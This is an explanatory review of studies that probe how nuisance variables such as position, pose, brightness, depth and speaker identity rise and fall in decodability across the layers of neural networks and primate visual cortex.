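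The networks had up to seven hidden layers of tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided that range into 30 bins, computed the mutual information from the binned activations, and tracked it through training. The layers gained information about the correct answer for a few hundred passes through the data, then lost information about the input over thousands more. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this second, "compression" phase to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights using small random batches of examples. They believed compression was largely responsible for the networks' success on new data.

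These phases occur over training time, whereas a probe curve is measured across the layers of a trained network. If the theory held, it would explain why a trained network has lost nuisance information, but a gain followed by a loss during training would not by itself produce a rise and fall with depth.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) challenged every part of this theory in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*. They reproduced the compression with tanh units, but with ReLUs the information about the input only grew. The tanh compression comes from the binning used to measure information. As training makes the weights larger, a tanh unit's output is more often close to −1 or 1. Most inputs then land in the two outermost bins, and the binned information shrinks towards one bit per unit. ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so they don't pile up at the top.

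Using random batches also made little difference. Tanh networks showed the same compression when trained on the full dataset at every step. Compression did not go together with good performance either, since some networks compressed but did poorly on new data and others did well without compressing.

In one of their experiments, they trained a linear network on 100 inputs, of which only 30 affected the correct answer. The network's information about the other 70, the nuisance variables, rose early in training and then fell, while its information about the relevant inputs kept growing. Its total information about the input did not fall. A network can therefore lose nuisance information without compressing its input overall, and a measure of total information would miss the loss.

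*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) showed that the binned measure had been tracking something other than the true mutual information between the input and a layer. In a network without noise, whose units have a smooth and strictly increasing response like tanh, the true value never changes in any useful way. It is infinite for continuous inputs, and for a finite set of inputs it almost always equals the entropy of that set, because any two inputs produce slightly different activations and a tiny difference counts as much as a large one. Achille and Soatto's limit on nuisance information also means little when the total is infinite, so their theory relies on noise or a real bottleneck.

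To get a meaningful quantity, Goldfeld and colleagues added a little random noise to every hidden unit. This barely affected performance. On MNIST, networks averaged 50 errors without noise and 51 with a moderate amount. With noise added, the information about the input fell in some cases and not in others, but it always tracked how tightly images of the same class clustered. The binned measure also tracked clustering, even in networks without noise.

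Later measurements haven't found a universal compression phase. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that ReLU networks sometimes compress, depending on their starting weights, but the effect mostly cancelled out over 50 runs. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) studied networks with activations coarse enough that the information could be computed exactly instead of estimated. Only the last hidden layer compressed with tanh, and no hidden layer did with ReLUs. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) used another method and found no clear large-scale compression, and the number of phases seemed to differ between layers.

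Clustering suggests where nuisance information might begin to fall. In the networks Wang and colleagues studied, compression began once the early layers had made the classes linearly separable. Images of the same object differ in position and pose, and these differences should start to shrink at that depth too.

Shrinking alone doesn't make a variable undecodable, though, because a probe can compensate for small activations with large weights. Clustering should therefore lower the probe curve only when the position signal shrinks relative to the noise, or when a ridge penalty keeps the probe's weights too small to compensate.

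## Which nuisance variables rise and fall in trained networks, and which do not?

The rise-and-fall pattern is common for properties that a network must compute from its input, such as contrast, the orientation of edges, or the distance from the camera to a surface. Properties that a linear probe can already read from the input, such as brightness, mostly just get harder to decode with depth. Pose falls only slightly in some networks, and training a network on a new task can turn a rising curve into a falling one. Some studies use non-linear probes or measure single units, so comparing the shapes of their curves makes more sense than comparing their scores.

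### Curves that only fall

Muratore and colleagues recorded the activations of 250 random units from each layer of VGG-16 on 1,500 ImageNet photographs. Each unit responds to only one patch of the photograph. They computed the mutual information between the unit's activation and a property of its patch, then divided by the property's entropy. A score of 1 means the activation completely determines the property. Unlike a linear probe, this score measures single units.

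Information about brightness fell steadily with depth in the trained network. It also fell in an untrained VGG-16, but from a much higher starting point, because the trained network's first layer already removes most of the difference in brightness. The nine weights of a random 3×3 filter often have mostly the same sign, so the filter responds to overall brightness. A trained filter usually has positive and negative weights that nearly cancel, so it responds to differences between neighbouring pixels.

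The patches grow with depth, from 3 by 3 pixels in the first layer to the whole picture in the last, so "brightness" means something different at each layer. This change could cause part of any slope. Comparing the trained and untrained networks at the same layer avoids the problem.

Position in a vision transformer behaves similarly. These networks cut an image into a grid of patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and add a learned vector that marks the token's position in the grid, so a linear probe can read the position from the start. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) compares a 12-layer transformer trained on category labels with a 12-layer DINOv2, which was trained without labels. In both, linear probe accuracy for token position fell from near perfect in the early layers to about 20% in the deepest, which is still above chance.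 Through layers 5 to 8, accuracy stayed much higher in DINOv2 than in the label-trained transformer.

The layout of the position signal also changed in the supervised network, where the signals for different places had collapsed from a two-dimensional grid towards a line by layer 5. In DINOv2 they kept the shape of a grid throughout. But finding an object takes more than each token's place in the grid. It also requires information about which tokens show the object, which must be computed.

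Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, controlled everything that varied in their images, each of which showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained separate copies of AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name the shape, the texture or the colour, using seven values of each, so chance was 14.3%. They then fitted linear probes for all three properties to the upper layers, which in AlexNet were the last convolutional stage and the two hidden fully connected layers.

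The two properties irrelevant to the task became harder to decode from layer to layer. They were also harder to decode than in an untrained network, though decoding accuracy stayed above chance. Hermann and Lampinen conclude that training partly suppresses irrelevant properties instead of just ignoring them.

The downward slope itself is weaker evidence of learning, because the architecture produced one even in the untrained AlexNet. Probes decoded colour perfectly from that network's last convolutional stage, but accuracy for all three properties dropped through the fully connected layers. Those layers had only 29 units each in this experiment, far fewer than in a standard AlexNet, so the probes had few inputs. Training lowered accuracy further for the irrelevant properties. Nobody probed the lower layers, so accuracy for shape or texture might have risen there before falling.

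### Curves that rise and then fall

In the trained VGG-16, information about contrast, edges and corners peaked by the fifth convolutional layer. Muratore and colleagues found no such peak for edges or corners in an untrained network. By the last layers, the trained network carried less information about contrast and edge orientation than the untrained one. Corner information fell more slowly and levelled off for a while in the middle layers.

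They also tested whether the fall in contrast information requires training, using hybrid networks with trained weights up to a certain layer and random weights after it. Contrast information kept rising through the random convolutional layers and dropped only at the second fully connected layer. If the architecture alone caused the fall, the information should have dropped in the random convolutional layers too. This result is some of the best evidence that training can remove a nuisance variable from individual units, although a probe on a whole layer might still recover it.

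Information about the object's category stayed low for about half the network's depth, increased gradually in the last convolutional layers and jumped in the fully connected ones. So edge information had begun to fall before category information grew much. Linear classifiers applied to groups of units also improved over these later layers. In the first half of the network, they did about as well on random weights as on trained ones.

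Muratore and colleagues compared these results with earlier recordings from four visual areas in anaesthetised rats, which had seen ten objects in 38 views each. In the later areas, single neurons carried less information about brightness and contrast and more about object identity. Other experiments had found fewer neurons tuned to a single edge orientation in later areas of both rat and monkey cortex. These findings match the falling part of the VGG-16 curves. The rat recordings can't confirm the rising part, because they begin at the primary visual cortex and leave out the retina and thalamus, where the rise would have to happen. The match for corners is looser, because tuning to several orientations at once increased along the recorded areas, while corner information in VGG-16 eventually declined.

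Linear probes show the pattern in a 12-layer vision transformer trained on categories. *From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) probed each image patch for two properties. One was whether an object boundary or other contour crosses the patch, in photographs that people had outlined by hand. The other was the average distance from the camera to the surfaces in the patch, in indoor scenes recorded with a depth sensor. The boundary score is average precision, where 1 is perfect.

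| Layer | Boundaries, trained | Boundaries, untrained | Distance error, trained | Distance error, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input tokens) | 0.456 | 0.392 | 112.7 cm | 119.5 cm |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.601 | 87.5 cm | 111.1 cm |
| 6 | 0.832 | 0.599 | 87.8 cm | 109.4 cm |
| 8 | 0.803 | 0.599 | 87.5 cm | 112.2 cm |
| 12 | 0.617 | 0.593 | 99.2 cm | 109.1 cm |

Both properties became easier to decode with depth, then harder. In the last layer, the trained network scored barely better on boundaries than the untrained one. The untrained network's boundary score climbs from 0.39 to 0.60 over the first few layers, a rise more than half as large as the trained network's, although Sanghavi calls the untrained curve flat. Even layers with random weights make boundaries easier to decode, perhaps because attention mixes in information from other patches.

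Sanghavi's main claim is that distance information peaks two to three layers after boundary information, because judging distance takes cues from the whole image. The linear probes support this only weakly. The boundary score had started to fall by layer 8, but distance error was as low at layer 5 as at layer 8, so distance has no clear peak at layer 8.

It is also unclear why both get worse in the last layer. Sanghavi suggests that this layer specialises in categories and discards geometry. But the classifier in this kind of transformer normally uses only the output for one extra token, the class token, not the last layer's outputs for the image patches. Training then doesn't directly optimise those patch outputs, so their geometry could degrade without benefiting the network. A non-linear probe did even worse on the last layer than the linear one, with an error of 126 cm, but it seems to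 have overfitted, so it can't show whether the information was gone.

To study how the network maintains distance information, Sanghavi took pairs of images with very different distances and copied activations from one to the other, but only along the distance probe's direction. When the edit was in the middle layers, 76% of its effect on the probe remained one layer later, but when it was in the early layers, less than 5% remained after two layers. The network therefore seems to recompute distance from other activations instead of only carrying it forward. The experiment measured the probes' predictions, so it doesn't show that the network uses distance to classify.

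*Figure-ground* information, meaning whether a patch belongs to the main object or to the background, also tends to peak in the middle layers. It is a nuisance variable for a classifier, since the category stays the same when the object moves and covers other patches. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) fitted linear probes to 25 pretrained transformers. On ordinary photographs, probe accuracy rose over the first few layers, peaked around the middle and dropped later in some models. Accuracy at each model's best layer was between 95.8% and 98.2%. A baseline that used only a patch's location scored 79.8%, because photographers tend to put the object in the centre. Probes on networks with random weights did much worse than probes on trained networks.

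This curve, measured on ordinary photographs, overstates how available figure-ground information is in the early layers. When the researchers tested the same probes on artificial images with random textures or simple shapes, the probes from early layers scored around chance. They had learned cues that accompany foreground objects in photographs, such as particular textures. The real rise is therefore probably steeper than the curve shows.

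### Pose in AlexNet

AlexNet lost little information about pose before the output, although Bakry and colleagues expected pose to conflict with categorisation more than any other variable. They used photographs of household objects on a turntable, taken from three heights, and kept the 34 categories in which different poses look different. For testing, they held out whole objects and all the images from the middle height.

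They decoded category with a linear classifier but pose with kernel ridge regression, a non-linear probe that predicts pose from an image's similarity to the training images. Because this probe can fit curved relationships that a linear probe would miss, their pose curve does not measure linearly decodable information.

| AlexNet layer | Category (linear) | Pose (non-linear) |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth convolutional layer | 58.6% | 67.4% |
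| First fully connected layer | 86.7% | 64.4% |

Pose decoding accuracy peaked at the fourth convolutional layer and declined slightly after that, but was still about 63% in the two hidden fully connected layers. Category accuracy rose almost steadily up to the first hidden fully connected layer and then fell, which is not surprising, since AlexNet was trained on ImageNet's categories and not these 34.

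It is hard to say how good 63% is, because the scale is unclear. Bakry and colleagues define the pose error as the angle between the true and predicted poses divided by 180°. If their percentages are 100% minus the average error, random guessing would score 50%, and 63% would mean the predictions were off by about 67° on average. But they also report 28% for a standard set of hand-designed edge features, which would be far worse than guessing. The comparison between layers is therefore more reliable than the percentages themselves.

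They next trained two copies of the network further on the turntable images, one to name the category and one to predict the pose. In the copy trained on categories, pose became slightly easier to decode at the last pooling layer and in both hidden fully connected layers, and no harder in the earlier layers. This may only mean that the network had become better at representing these particular objects, but it shows that a network can learn the categories without losing pose information from its hidden layers.

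At the output layer, by contrast, the views of each object varied along roughly a single direction after the category training, although the pose score was just under 50%, only slightly lower than before. A full turn of an object traces a closed loop, and flattening a loop onto a line puts different poses at the same point. This network therefore loses most pose information in the final step, where it produces its category scores, rather than gradually over the later layers.

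### Curves that change with further training

If the task determines which variables are nuisances, training the same network on a different task should change its curves. *From Recovery to Drop-off* (Hackett, Denis-Remillard and Cassou, 2026) tested this with two 36-layer models. Molmo2-ER is a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. MolmoAct2-LIBERO is the same model after further training to control a robot arm.

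Hackett and colleagues probed every layer for each pixel's distance from the camera, using another network's estimates as the correct answers. Their probe was a small non-linear network that produces a full distance map. The score is the share of pixels whose predicted distance is within a factor of 1.25 of the correct one, after rescaling.

The original model's score fell and then rose, from about 0.71 at the start to 0.66 near layer 8 and then to its highest value, about 0.76, in the final layers. After the robot training, the score was lower at every layer. Over the last eight layers it fell by 0.123, while the original model's rose by 0.040. At the last layer it was 0.506, compared with 0.752 for the original model.

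A linear probe gave curves of a similar shape within each model, so the non-linear probe didn't create the pattern. To find the part of the network responsible, Hackett and colleagues deleted the outputs of the feedforward networks in the last three layers and fitted a new probe. The robot model's score rose from 0.506 to 0.584, while the original model's rose by only 0.015. The robot model's late feedforward networks had therefore learned to add something that obscures distance.

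In the model that has to reach for objects, the module that produces the arm's movements reads from every layer, so the last layers don't have to pass distance on. This could explain why distance gets harder to decode in that model. The recovery in the original model is easier to explain, because someone may ask it which of two objects is closer, so distance isn't clearly a nuisance variable for it. The dip at the start also needs a different interpretation from a dip in an ordinary classifier, because a separate vision network processes the image before the first probed layer, and any initial rise could have happened there.

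Speech allows a cleaner test, because speaker identity is a nuisance when transcribing speech but the target when identifying speakers. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) fitted linear probes to three versions of wav2vec2, a 12-layer speech transformer. One had only self-supervised training on unlabelled recordings, while the other two were then trained further, one to transcribe speech and the other to identify speakers. Speaker identity became easier to decode towards the later layers in the self-supervised and speaker-identification versions, and harder in the transcription version. Since all three share an architecture and initial training, the difference must come from the later training.

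The result for the self-supervised version may not hold generally. *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* (2025) reports that in other self-supervised speech models, probes identified speakers best in layers 2 to 4 and less well in layers 5 to 9. The speaker curves were noisy, especially near the last layers, where one French model did worse than a model with random weights. The two studies used different recordings, and Shen and colleagues found that speaker effects vary a lot between datasets.

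*Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (Rahul, B. S. and colleagues, 2026) studies Gemma-4-12B, a language model that accepts audio. The model cuts a recording into 40-millisecond frames and applies a single linear map to each before the first of its 48 layers, so the curve starts from the sound wave itself. Most other audio models put a separate speech network in front, which hides the first part of the curve.

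They used 4,620 recorded sentences and tested each linear probe on speakers absent from its training data, except when the task was to identify speakers. The table shows R² for pitch and loudness, and F1 for the other two variables. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms in one score between 0 and 1.

| Variable | Best layer | Last layer | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.93 (layer 4) | 0.24 | about −0.06 |
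| Loudness | 0.94 (layer 5) | 0.03 | about −0.06 |
| Whether the vocal cords are vibrating | 0.87 (layer 7) | 0.62 | about 0.50 |
| Which of 57 speech sounds | 0.65 (layer 11) | 0.08 | about 0.015 |

Speaker identity was easiest to decode in the early-to-middle layers and became much harder to decode in the deeper ones. The identity probe was tested on new sentences from speakers in its training data. The speaker's sex remained easier to decode than identity, perhaps because the deeper layers kept some information about pitch, which differs on average between men and women.

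### What predicts the shape

How a variable is encoded in the input largely determines whether its linear probe score can rise with depth. In Gemma, pitch started with an R² of −0.02, even though the sound wave contains it, and became readable in the first few layers. A note can be at any point in its cycle when a frame begins, so each sample is about as likely to be positive as negative, whatever the pitch. A weighted sum of the samples therefore carries almost no information about pitch. Image brightness is already a weighted sum of pixels, and a transformer adds token position directly to its input, so neither score has much room to rise.

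How the input encodes a variable also affects whether a probe can decode it when the network has no use for it. Hermann and Lampinen trained small fully connected networks on lists of ones and zeros that contained two properties. A linear probe could read one property from the input but not the other, which depended on whether the number of ones in a group was odd or even. At the last hidden layer, they could decode the easy property fairly well even when it was useless for the task. They could reliably decode the difficult one only when the network was using it, and non-linear probes did little better. So a rise in the probe score for a variable that is hard to compute hints that the network has some use for it, but a high score for an easy variable does not.

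**Whether a variable is a nuisance** predicts the fall in its decodability less well than one might expect. Words are made of speech sounds, so a model that understands speech has good reason to work them out. Yet the decodability of speech sounds rose and fell with depth in Gemma, as it did for pitch. In another of Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, an object's shape and colour each predicted the correct answer perfectly. AlexNet relied on colour, and shape became harder to decode than in an untrained network at two of the three layers. Shape was not a nuisance variable in Achille and Soatto's sense, since it carried full information about the answer. Later layers can do without these variables, either because earlier layers have already used them or because another variable provides the same information.

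**Architecture and pooling** can make nuisance information fall without any learning, as the untrained AlexNet shows. But pooling doesn't affect all nuisance variables alike. Bakry and colleagues compared the arrangement of an object's views in each layer with a perfect circle and found the best match at AlexNet's last pooling layer. They suggest that pooling removes small shifts in position, which would otherwise obscure the pose. Pooling can therefore lower the curve for position and raise the one for pose. Likewise, averaging over a whole recording removes the order of the sounds but keeps the speaker's voice, which is the same throughout. It also matters which activations feed the output, because training puts no direct pressure on the others to keep or remove information.

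The training objective has its greatest effect on the later layers. It determined whether speaker identity rose or fell in wav2vec2, and whether distance recovered in the Molmo models. Correlations in the training data matter little unless they are strong. Hermann and Lampinen varied how often an object's colour or texture predicted the shape the network had to name. The network suppressed the correlated property by about the same amount until it predicted the shape in 90% of the images. At that level, the property became slightly easier to decode than before training.

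Position and pose information could well have risen and fallen for these reasons in the small network of Patel and colleagues, since it took a maximum at every unit and was trained only to name objects. But the same pattern doesn't hold for all classifiers. AlexNet kept most of its pose information up to the last hidden layer, and in some other classifiers position and pose keep getting easier to decode up to that layer.

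## Why do some studies find nuisance information rising up to the last hidden layer?

Studies that find this mostly use harder images, with objects pasted onto cluttered backgrounds, and they stop measuring before the output. Clutter makes an object's position and size hard to read from the pixels, so the probe score starts low and can rise with depth. A classifier can keep these variables up to its last hidden layer because it can store them along directions that don't interfere with identity. Researchers have tested some parts of this explanation directly, but the evidence for other parts is indirect.

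### Position, size and pose in monkey cortex

The best-known result of this kind comes from a 2016 study of macaques by DiCarlo's laboratory at MIT. It compared V4, a middle stage of the visual pathway, with inferotemporal cortex (IT), the last stage. The researchers made 5,760 images from 64 three-dimensional objects in eight categories, such as boats, chairs and faces. They varied each object's position, size and pose at random and placed it on a randomly chosen photograph, so the background gave no clue to the category. They then fitted linear classifiers and regressions to the neural activity the images produced.

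Every property measured was easier to decode from IT than from V4, even position, which neuroscientists often regard as a low-level feature that later areas discard.

The laboratory also probed an artificial network that it had trained only to categorise objects. Probes for position, size and pose, as well as category, did best on the top hidden layer. The results showed no sign of the fall that Patel and colleagues reported in 2015.

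The result changed for simple images. With small patches of grating on a plain grey background, probes for position and orientation scored higher in the earlier visual areas than in IT. The brain areas and the type of probe were the same, so whether this information rises or falls toward IT must depend partly on the images.

### Why clutter leaves room for a rise

A row of five pixels, numbered −2 to 2, is enough to show the effect. The object is a single pixel of brightness 2, equally likely to be at any position. Each of the other four pixels is 0 on a plain background and randomly +1 or −1 on a cluttered one. The hidden layer computes ReLU(pixel − 1) for each pixel.

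| Layer | Position, plain background | Position, cluttered background |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | R² = 1 | R² = 0.5 |
| Hidden layer | R² = 1 | R² = 1 |

On the plain background, a weighted sum of the pixels with weights −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 equals the object's position exactly. With clutter, any such sum also picks up the background, and the best linear probe on the pixels explains only half the variance in position. The ReLUs then remove the background, because only the object's pixel exceeds 1. The curve for position therefore rises with depth when there is clutter, but without clutter it starts at its maximum and can only stay level or fall.

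The comparison between gratings and objects fits this account, but it doesn't isolate the effect of clutter. The gratings differed from the other images in the object and how much it varied, as well as in the background.

Two brain-imaging studies with plain images gave less clear-cut results. In *Position Information Encoded by Population Activity in Hierarchical Visual Areas*, Majima, Sukhanov and colleagues (2017) scanned five people as they followed a checkered ball drifting around an otherwise empty field. They predicted the ball's position from activity in each visual area and correlated the predictions with its true position. In *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks*, Karami, Nigam and colleagues (2026) scanned two macaques looking at full-screen gratings with one of two tilts. They used linear classifiers to decode the tilt, with chance accuracy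 at 50%.

| Visual area | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Tilt, monkey R | Tilt, monkey P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 66.1% | 66.5% |
| V2 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 60.0% | 67.5% |
| V3 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 57.5% | 63.2% |
| V4 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 59.4% | 67.3% |
| Object area (people) or posterior IT (monkeys) | 0.66 | 0.35 | 63.8% | 57.2% |
| Face area (people) or anterior IT (monkeys) | 0.66 | 0.40 | 59.9% | 59.4% |

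As expected for plain images, none of the four columns rises steadily from V1 to the last area. But only vertical position clearly falls. The differences between areas in horizontal position were not statistically significant, and tilt remained decodable in IT in both monkeys. Karami and colleagues describe orientation as re-emerging in IT. The scores fit this description only in monkey R, where they dip in V3 and partly recover, while in monkey P they are lower in IT than in V4.

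These scans are a coarse measure because each point averages the activity of many neurons and the areas differ in size, so differences of a few percentage points between areas mean little. But the scans do show that a late visual area can retain simple nuisance variables even when they were easy to decode from the start.

### Removing the clutter

Thorat, Aldegheri and Kietzmann (2021), in *Category-orthogonal object features guide information processing in recurrent neural networks*, tested clutter more directly by training the same network with and without it. The network had two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. It was recurrent, meaning its layers also sent signals back to earlier layers and to the input, and it processed each image in four passes. Each cluttered image contained one intact object, either a handwritten digit or an item of clothing, among seven scrambled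 ones. The network had to classify the intact object into one of 20 categories, and it was right 81.2% of the time.

The object's horizontal and vertical location, orientation and scale each took one of two values, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Averaged over these variables and all layers, linear probe accuracy rose from 65.2% on the first pass to 73.0%, 82.5% and 84.9% on the next three. The rise also occurred for characters from a Japanese script that the network had never been trained to classify. The network could barely classify them, but probes could decode their location, orientation and scale.

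When Thorat and colleagues trained the network without clutter, probe accuracy was higher overall and changed less from pass to pass. This supports the idea that clutter causes the rise, because the network has less left to work out without it. However, accuracy still didn't fall when the clutter was removed. The experiment also measured changes over time, so it doesn't show what would happen across the layers of an ordinary feedforward network.

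Thorat and colleagues also tested whether the network uses this information, which the 2015 experiment did not do. They ran a second copy of the network on an altered image, for example with the object moved to another quadrant, and fed the copy's feedback signals into the original run. As a control, they fed in a scrambled version of the same signals. They measured the importance of a variable as

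(accuracy with scrambled signals − accuracy with misleading signals) / original accuracy

Misleading signals about location did more harm than scrambled ones when sent to the input on the third and fourth passes, when the network was filtering out most of the clutter. Misleading signals about orientation and scale did harm in the convolutional layers. In the network trained without clutter, these effects were absent at the input and very small elsewhere.

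So the network computes the object's location and uses it to identify the object, as Patel and colleagues had proposed. But it doesn't do this at every layer where a probe succeeds. Misleading signals in the fully connected layer's connection to itself had no important effect, and removing that connection didn't reduce accuracy.

### Keeping a variable without letting it interfere

A network that has finished using an object's pose can keep the pose without letting it interfere with the object's identity. Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, distinguish two ways to prevent interference. Invariance reduces the effect of pose on the activations, while factorisation leaves the effect in place but confines it to directions that other variables don't use.

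They measure both with variances. Let V(pose) be the variance of the activations when only pose changes, and V(all) the variance over all the images. Let V(pose, shared) be the part of V(pose) that lies along the directions in which everything else moves the activations. Then

factorisation = 1 − V(pose, shared) / V(pose)

invariance = 1 − V(pose) / V(all)

To find the shared directions, Lindsey and Issa took 100 scenes and made ten versions of each with different poses. They averaged a layer's activations over each scene's ten versions, which removes most of the effect of pose. They then kept enough of the main directions in which the 100 averages differ to cover 90% of the variance. They did the same for background, lighting and camera viewpoint. Their "pose" includes the object's position and size as well as its angle.

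For example, suppose everything except pose moves the activations along a single direction, with a variance of 8.

| Effect of pose | Factorisation | Invariance |
|---|---|---|
| Variance 2, at right angles to that direction | 1 | 0.8 |
| Variance 2, at 45° to it | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Variance 2, along it | 0 | 0.8 |
| Variance 0.08, at 45° to it | 0.5 | 0.99 |

Neither measure is a probe score. In the second row, a linear probe could still read both pose and the other variable perfectly if there were no noise, because their directions differ. Lindsey and Issa confirmed in a simulation that overlap matters when the data are noisy and training examples are few. Factorisation also doesn't depend on how the poses are arranged within their own directions, so a layer could score 1 and still encode pose along a curve that a linear probe can't decode.

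#### What training does

Lindsey and Issa applied these measures to the last layer before the output in many trained networks, and compared these networks to a ResNet-50 with random weights. The trained networks factorised all four variables more strongly. Training typically raised invariance to background and lighting but lowered it for pose and viewpoint.

Lindsey and Issa found that training increased the share of variation in the last hidden layer due to pose and viewpoint, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that late layers marginalise over every nuisance variable. But if training shrinks the effect of background and lighting, the share due to pose rises even if pose moves the activations no more than before. Lindsey and Issa also looked only at the last five layers of each network, so their results can't show whether pose information had peaked before those layers.

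*Limits to visual representational correspondence* reports a related result for 14 convolutional networks. Object representations became less tolerant of changes, such as those in viewing conditions, with depth in these networks, whereas in the human brain they become more tolerant from lower to higher visual areas. The networks may group the views of each object without keeping the relationships between objects the same across views.

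#### The rotation test

Lindsey and Issa also analysed existing recordings from macaque V4 and IT, with 128 recording sites in each area. Both factorisation and invariance increased from V4 to IT. The increase in invariance is compatible with the finding that position and size are easier to decode from IT, because a variable can account for less of the activity and still be easier to decode if its remaining effect overlaps less with the effects of other variables.

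To find out how much this separation matters for identity, they altered the recorded data. Let x be the activity produced by one image and m the average activity for the object it shows. They replaced x with

x′ = W m + (x − m)

where W is a rotation. The term x − m, which holds the variation due to pose, position and background, stays the same. The rotation turns the averages for the different objects so that they differ along the same directions in which the images of each object vary most. The objects' averages are as far apart as before, and the images of each object are as spread out as before, so invariance doesn't change. Only factorisation falls.

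Identity became much harder to decode in both areas, so invariance alone can't explain how well a linear probe decodes identity from these neurons. The rotation is an extreme case, because it aligns the two kinds of variation as closely as possible, and it changes the data rather than the monkey's brain. It shows that the arrangement of the two kinds of variation affects how well a linear probe can decode identity, but it doesn't show how the brain reads IT.

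Networks with stronger factorisation also tended to predict brain activity and behaviour better across 12 datasets from monkeys and people. Networks with more invariance to pose and viewpoint didn't tend to predict them better. Lindsey and Issa point out that this evidence is correlational, since they didn't train any network to factorise more.

### Viewpoint in a face-recognition network

A face-recognition network can retain viewpoint information up to its last hidden layer, even though recognising a face calls for ignoring the direction it is turned in. Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Single unit status in deep convolutional neural network codes for face identification*, probed the 512 units just before the output of such a network, using 22,357 images of 3,531 people. Identification was almost perfect, and linear regression also predicted how far a face was turned to the side,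 with an error of 7.35° for people whose images it had not been fitted to.

On average, differences between people explained 69% of the variance in a unit's activation, whereas viewpoint explained 0.2%. Two randomly chosen units were enough to identify people better than chance. Predicting viewpoint was no better than chance with 32 units, and predicting it accurately required nearly half of the layer's 512 units.

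Parde and colleagues then ranked the directions of the activation space by how much the activations vary along them. Identity was mostly in the first 150 directions or so, and viewpoint mostly beyond the 200th. This explains how a probe can read viewpoint even though the activations vary little with it. The choice of method could therefore reverse the result. A researcher who kept only the 100 most variable directions before fitting a probe, to give every layer the same number of features, might conclude that the network had discarded viewpoint.

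The study covers a single layer, so it can't show whether viewpoint information was rising or falling there. It does show that training a network to recognize identity doesn't have to remove viewpoint information before the output.

### How training and variation affect the last layers

Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar (2026), in *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, found that training macaques to recognise objects made most of the nuisance variables they tested easier to decode from IT. They compared recordings from three macaques trained on eight objects, shown in varied positions, sizes and poses on unrelated backgrounds, with recordings from three untrained macaques. If naming objects gave the visual system a reason to discard nuisance variables, training should have made them harder to decode.

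| Variable decoded from IT | Difference in trained monkeys |
|---|---|
| Object identity | +23% |
| Horizontal position | +21% |
| Vertical position | +21% |
| Size | +50% |
| Distance from the centre of gaze | +34% |
| Rotation, about each of three axes | No significant difference |

The monkeys earned rewards only for choosing the right object, not directly for keeping track of position or size. Each group had three animals, and none were recorded both before and after training, so some of the difference between the groups could reflect differences between individual animals. For identity, however, the gap was larger than individual variation would explain.

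Sörensen and colleagues then trained 660 versions of existing artificial networks on the same task and images. Of these, 208 performed about as well as the monkeys, and 59 of those also matched the changes in how IT represented identity. These 59 best predicted the changes in how IT represented position and size, which the researchers had not used to select them. All groups of networks correctly predicted little change for rotation. The layers that corresponded to IT were usually in the last third of the network but not at the very end, so the result provides little evidence about the final hidden layer.

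The variety in the training images may explain why training has this effect. In *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) used a 3D graphics engine to generate up to 100 million images of objects from 117 categories, each with a random position, distance and rotation. They trained copies of a ResNet on the same images to predict different variables, such as only the object's distance or only its category.

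They then controlled how much the other variables varied during training, which directly tests the effect of the range of variation. The more a variable varied, the better networks represented it, even when they weren't trained to predict it. The networks learned to encode changes that didn't affect the answer rather than becoming invariant to them. A network trained only on chairs in the centre of the frame doesn't need to learn about position, but it has to account for position if the chairs appear all over the frame.

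The range of variation in the images used for probing, as well as those used for training, could affect the curve. If objects barely move, position explains little of the activations' variance at any layer, and the other variables can easily hide it. DiCarlo's laboratory made images with low, medium and high variation, but its comparison between cluttered objects and gratings didn't isolate this factor.

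Xie and colleagues' networks had similar early and middle layers, whichever variable they were trained to predict. In those layers, two networks trained on different variables were often no more different than two trained on the same variable from different starting weights. The networks diverged in the last few layers, and those trained to predict rotation diverged most. So an experiment whose measurements stop a layer or two earlier than another's can miss the layers where the training task matters most.

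### Stopping before the output

The output layer can carry little information about pose. If a network gives the same category scores for every view of a mug, no probe can recover the view from those scores. The last hidden layer can still encode pose, because the output weights can discard it. A plot of probe accuracy for pose that includes the output layer may therefore fall at its last point even if the hidden layers lose no pose information.

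Bakry and colleagues tested this directly by measuring pose information in both the hidden layers and the output of AlexNet. The copy they trained further on categories kept pose information in its hidden layers but lost most of it at the output. Their pose probe was non-linear, so linear probes could give a different curve.

We can't be sure this explains the 2015 result, because the layer numbering in Patel and colleagues' charts is ambiguous and the last point could be either a hidden layer or the output. If it was the output, some of the fall they reported would be expected, and we would learn little from it about how the hidden layers work.

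### Does spatial pooling remove position?

Pooling is a natural suspect because the 2015 network took a maximum at every unit. If a layer keeps only one maximum over the whole image for each feature, position is mostly lost. But pooling over limited, overlapping regions need not have this effect. Suppose two units respond to an object at position x with strengths

r₁ = exp(−(x − a)² / 2s²) and r₂ = exp(−(x + a)² / 2s²)

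where a and −a are the centres of their regions and s is the width. Each unit responds over a broad area and gives only a rough idea of where the object is. Together they give it exactly, because ln(r₁/r₂) = 2ax/s².

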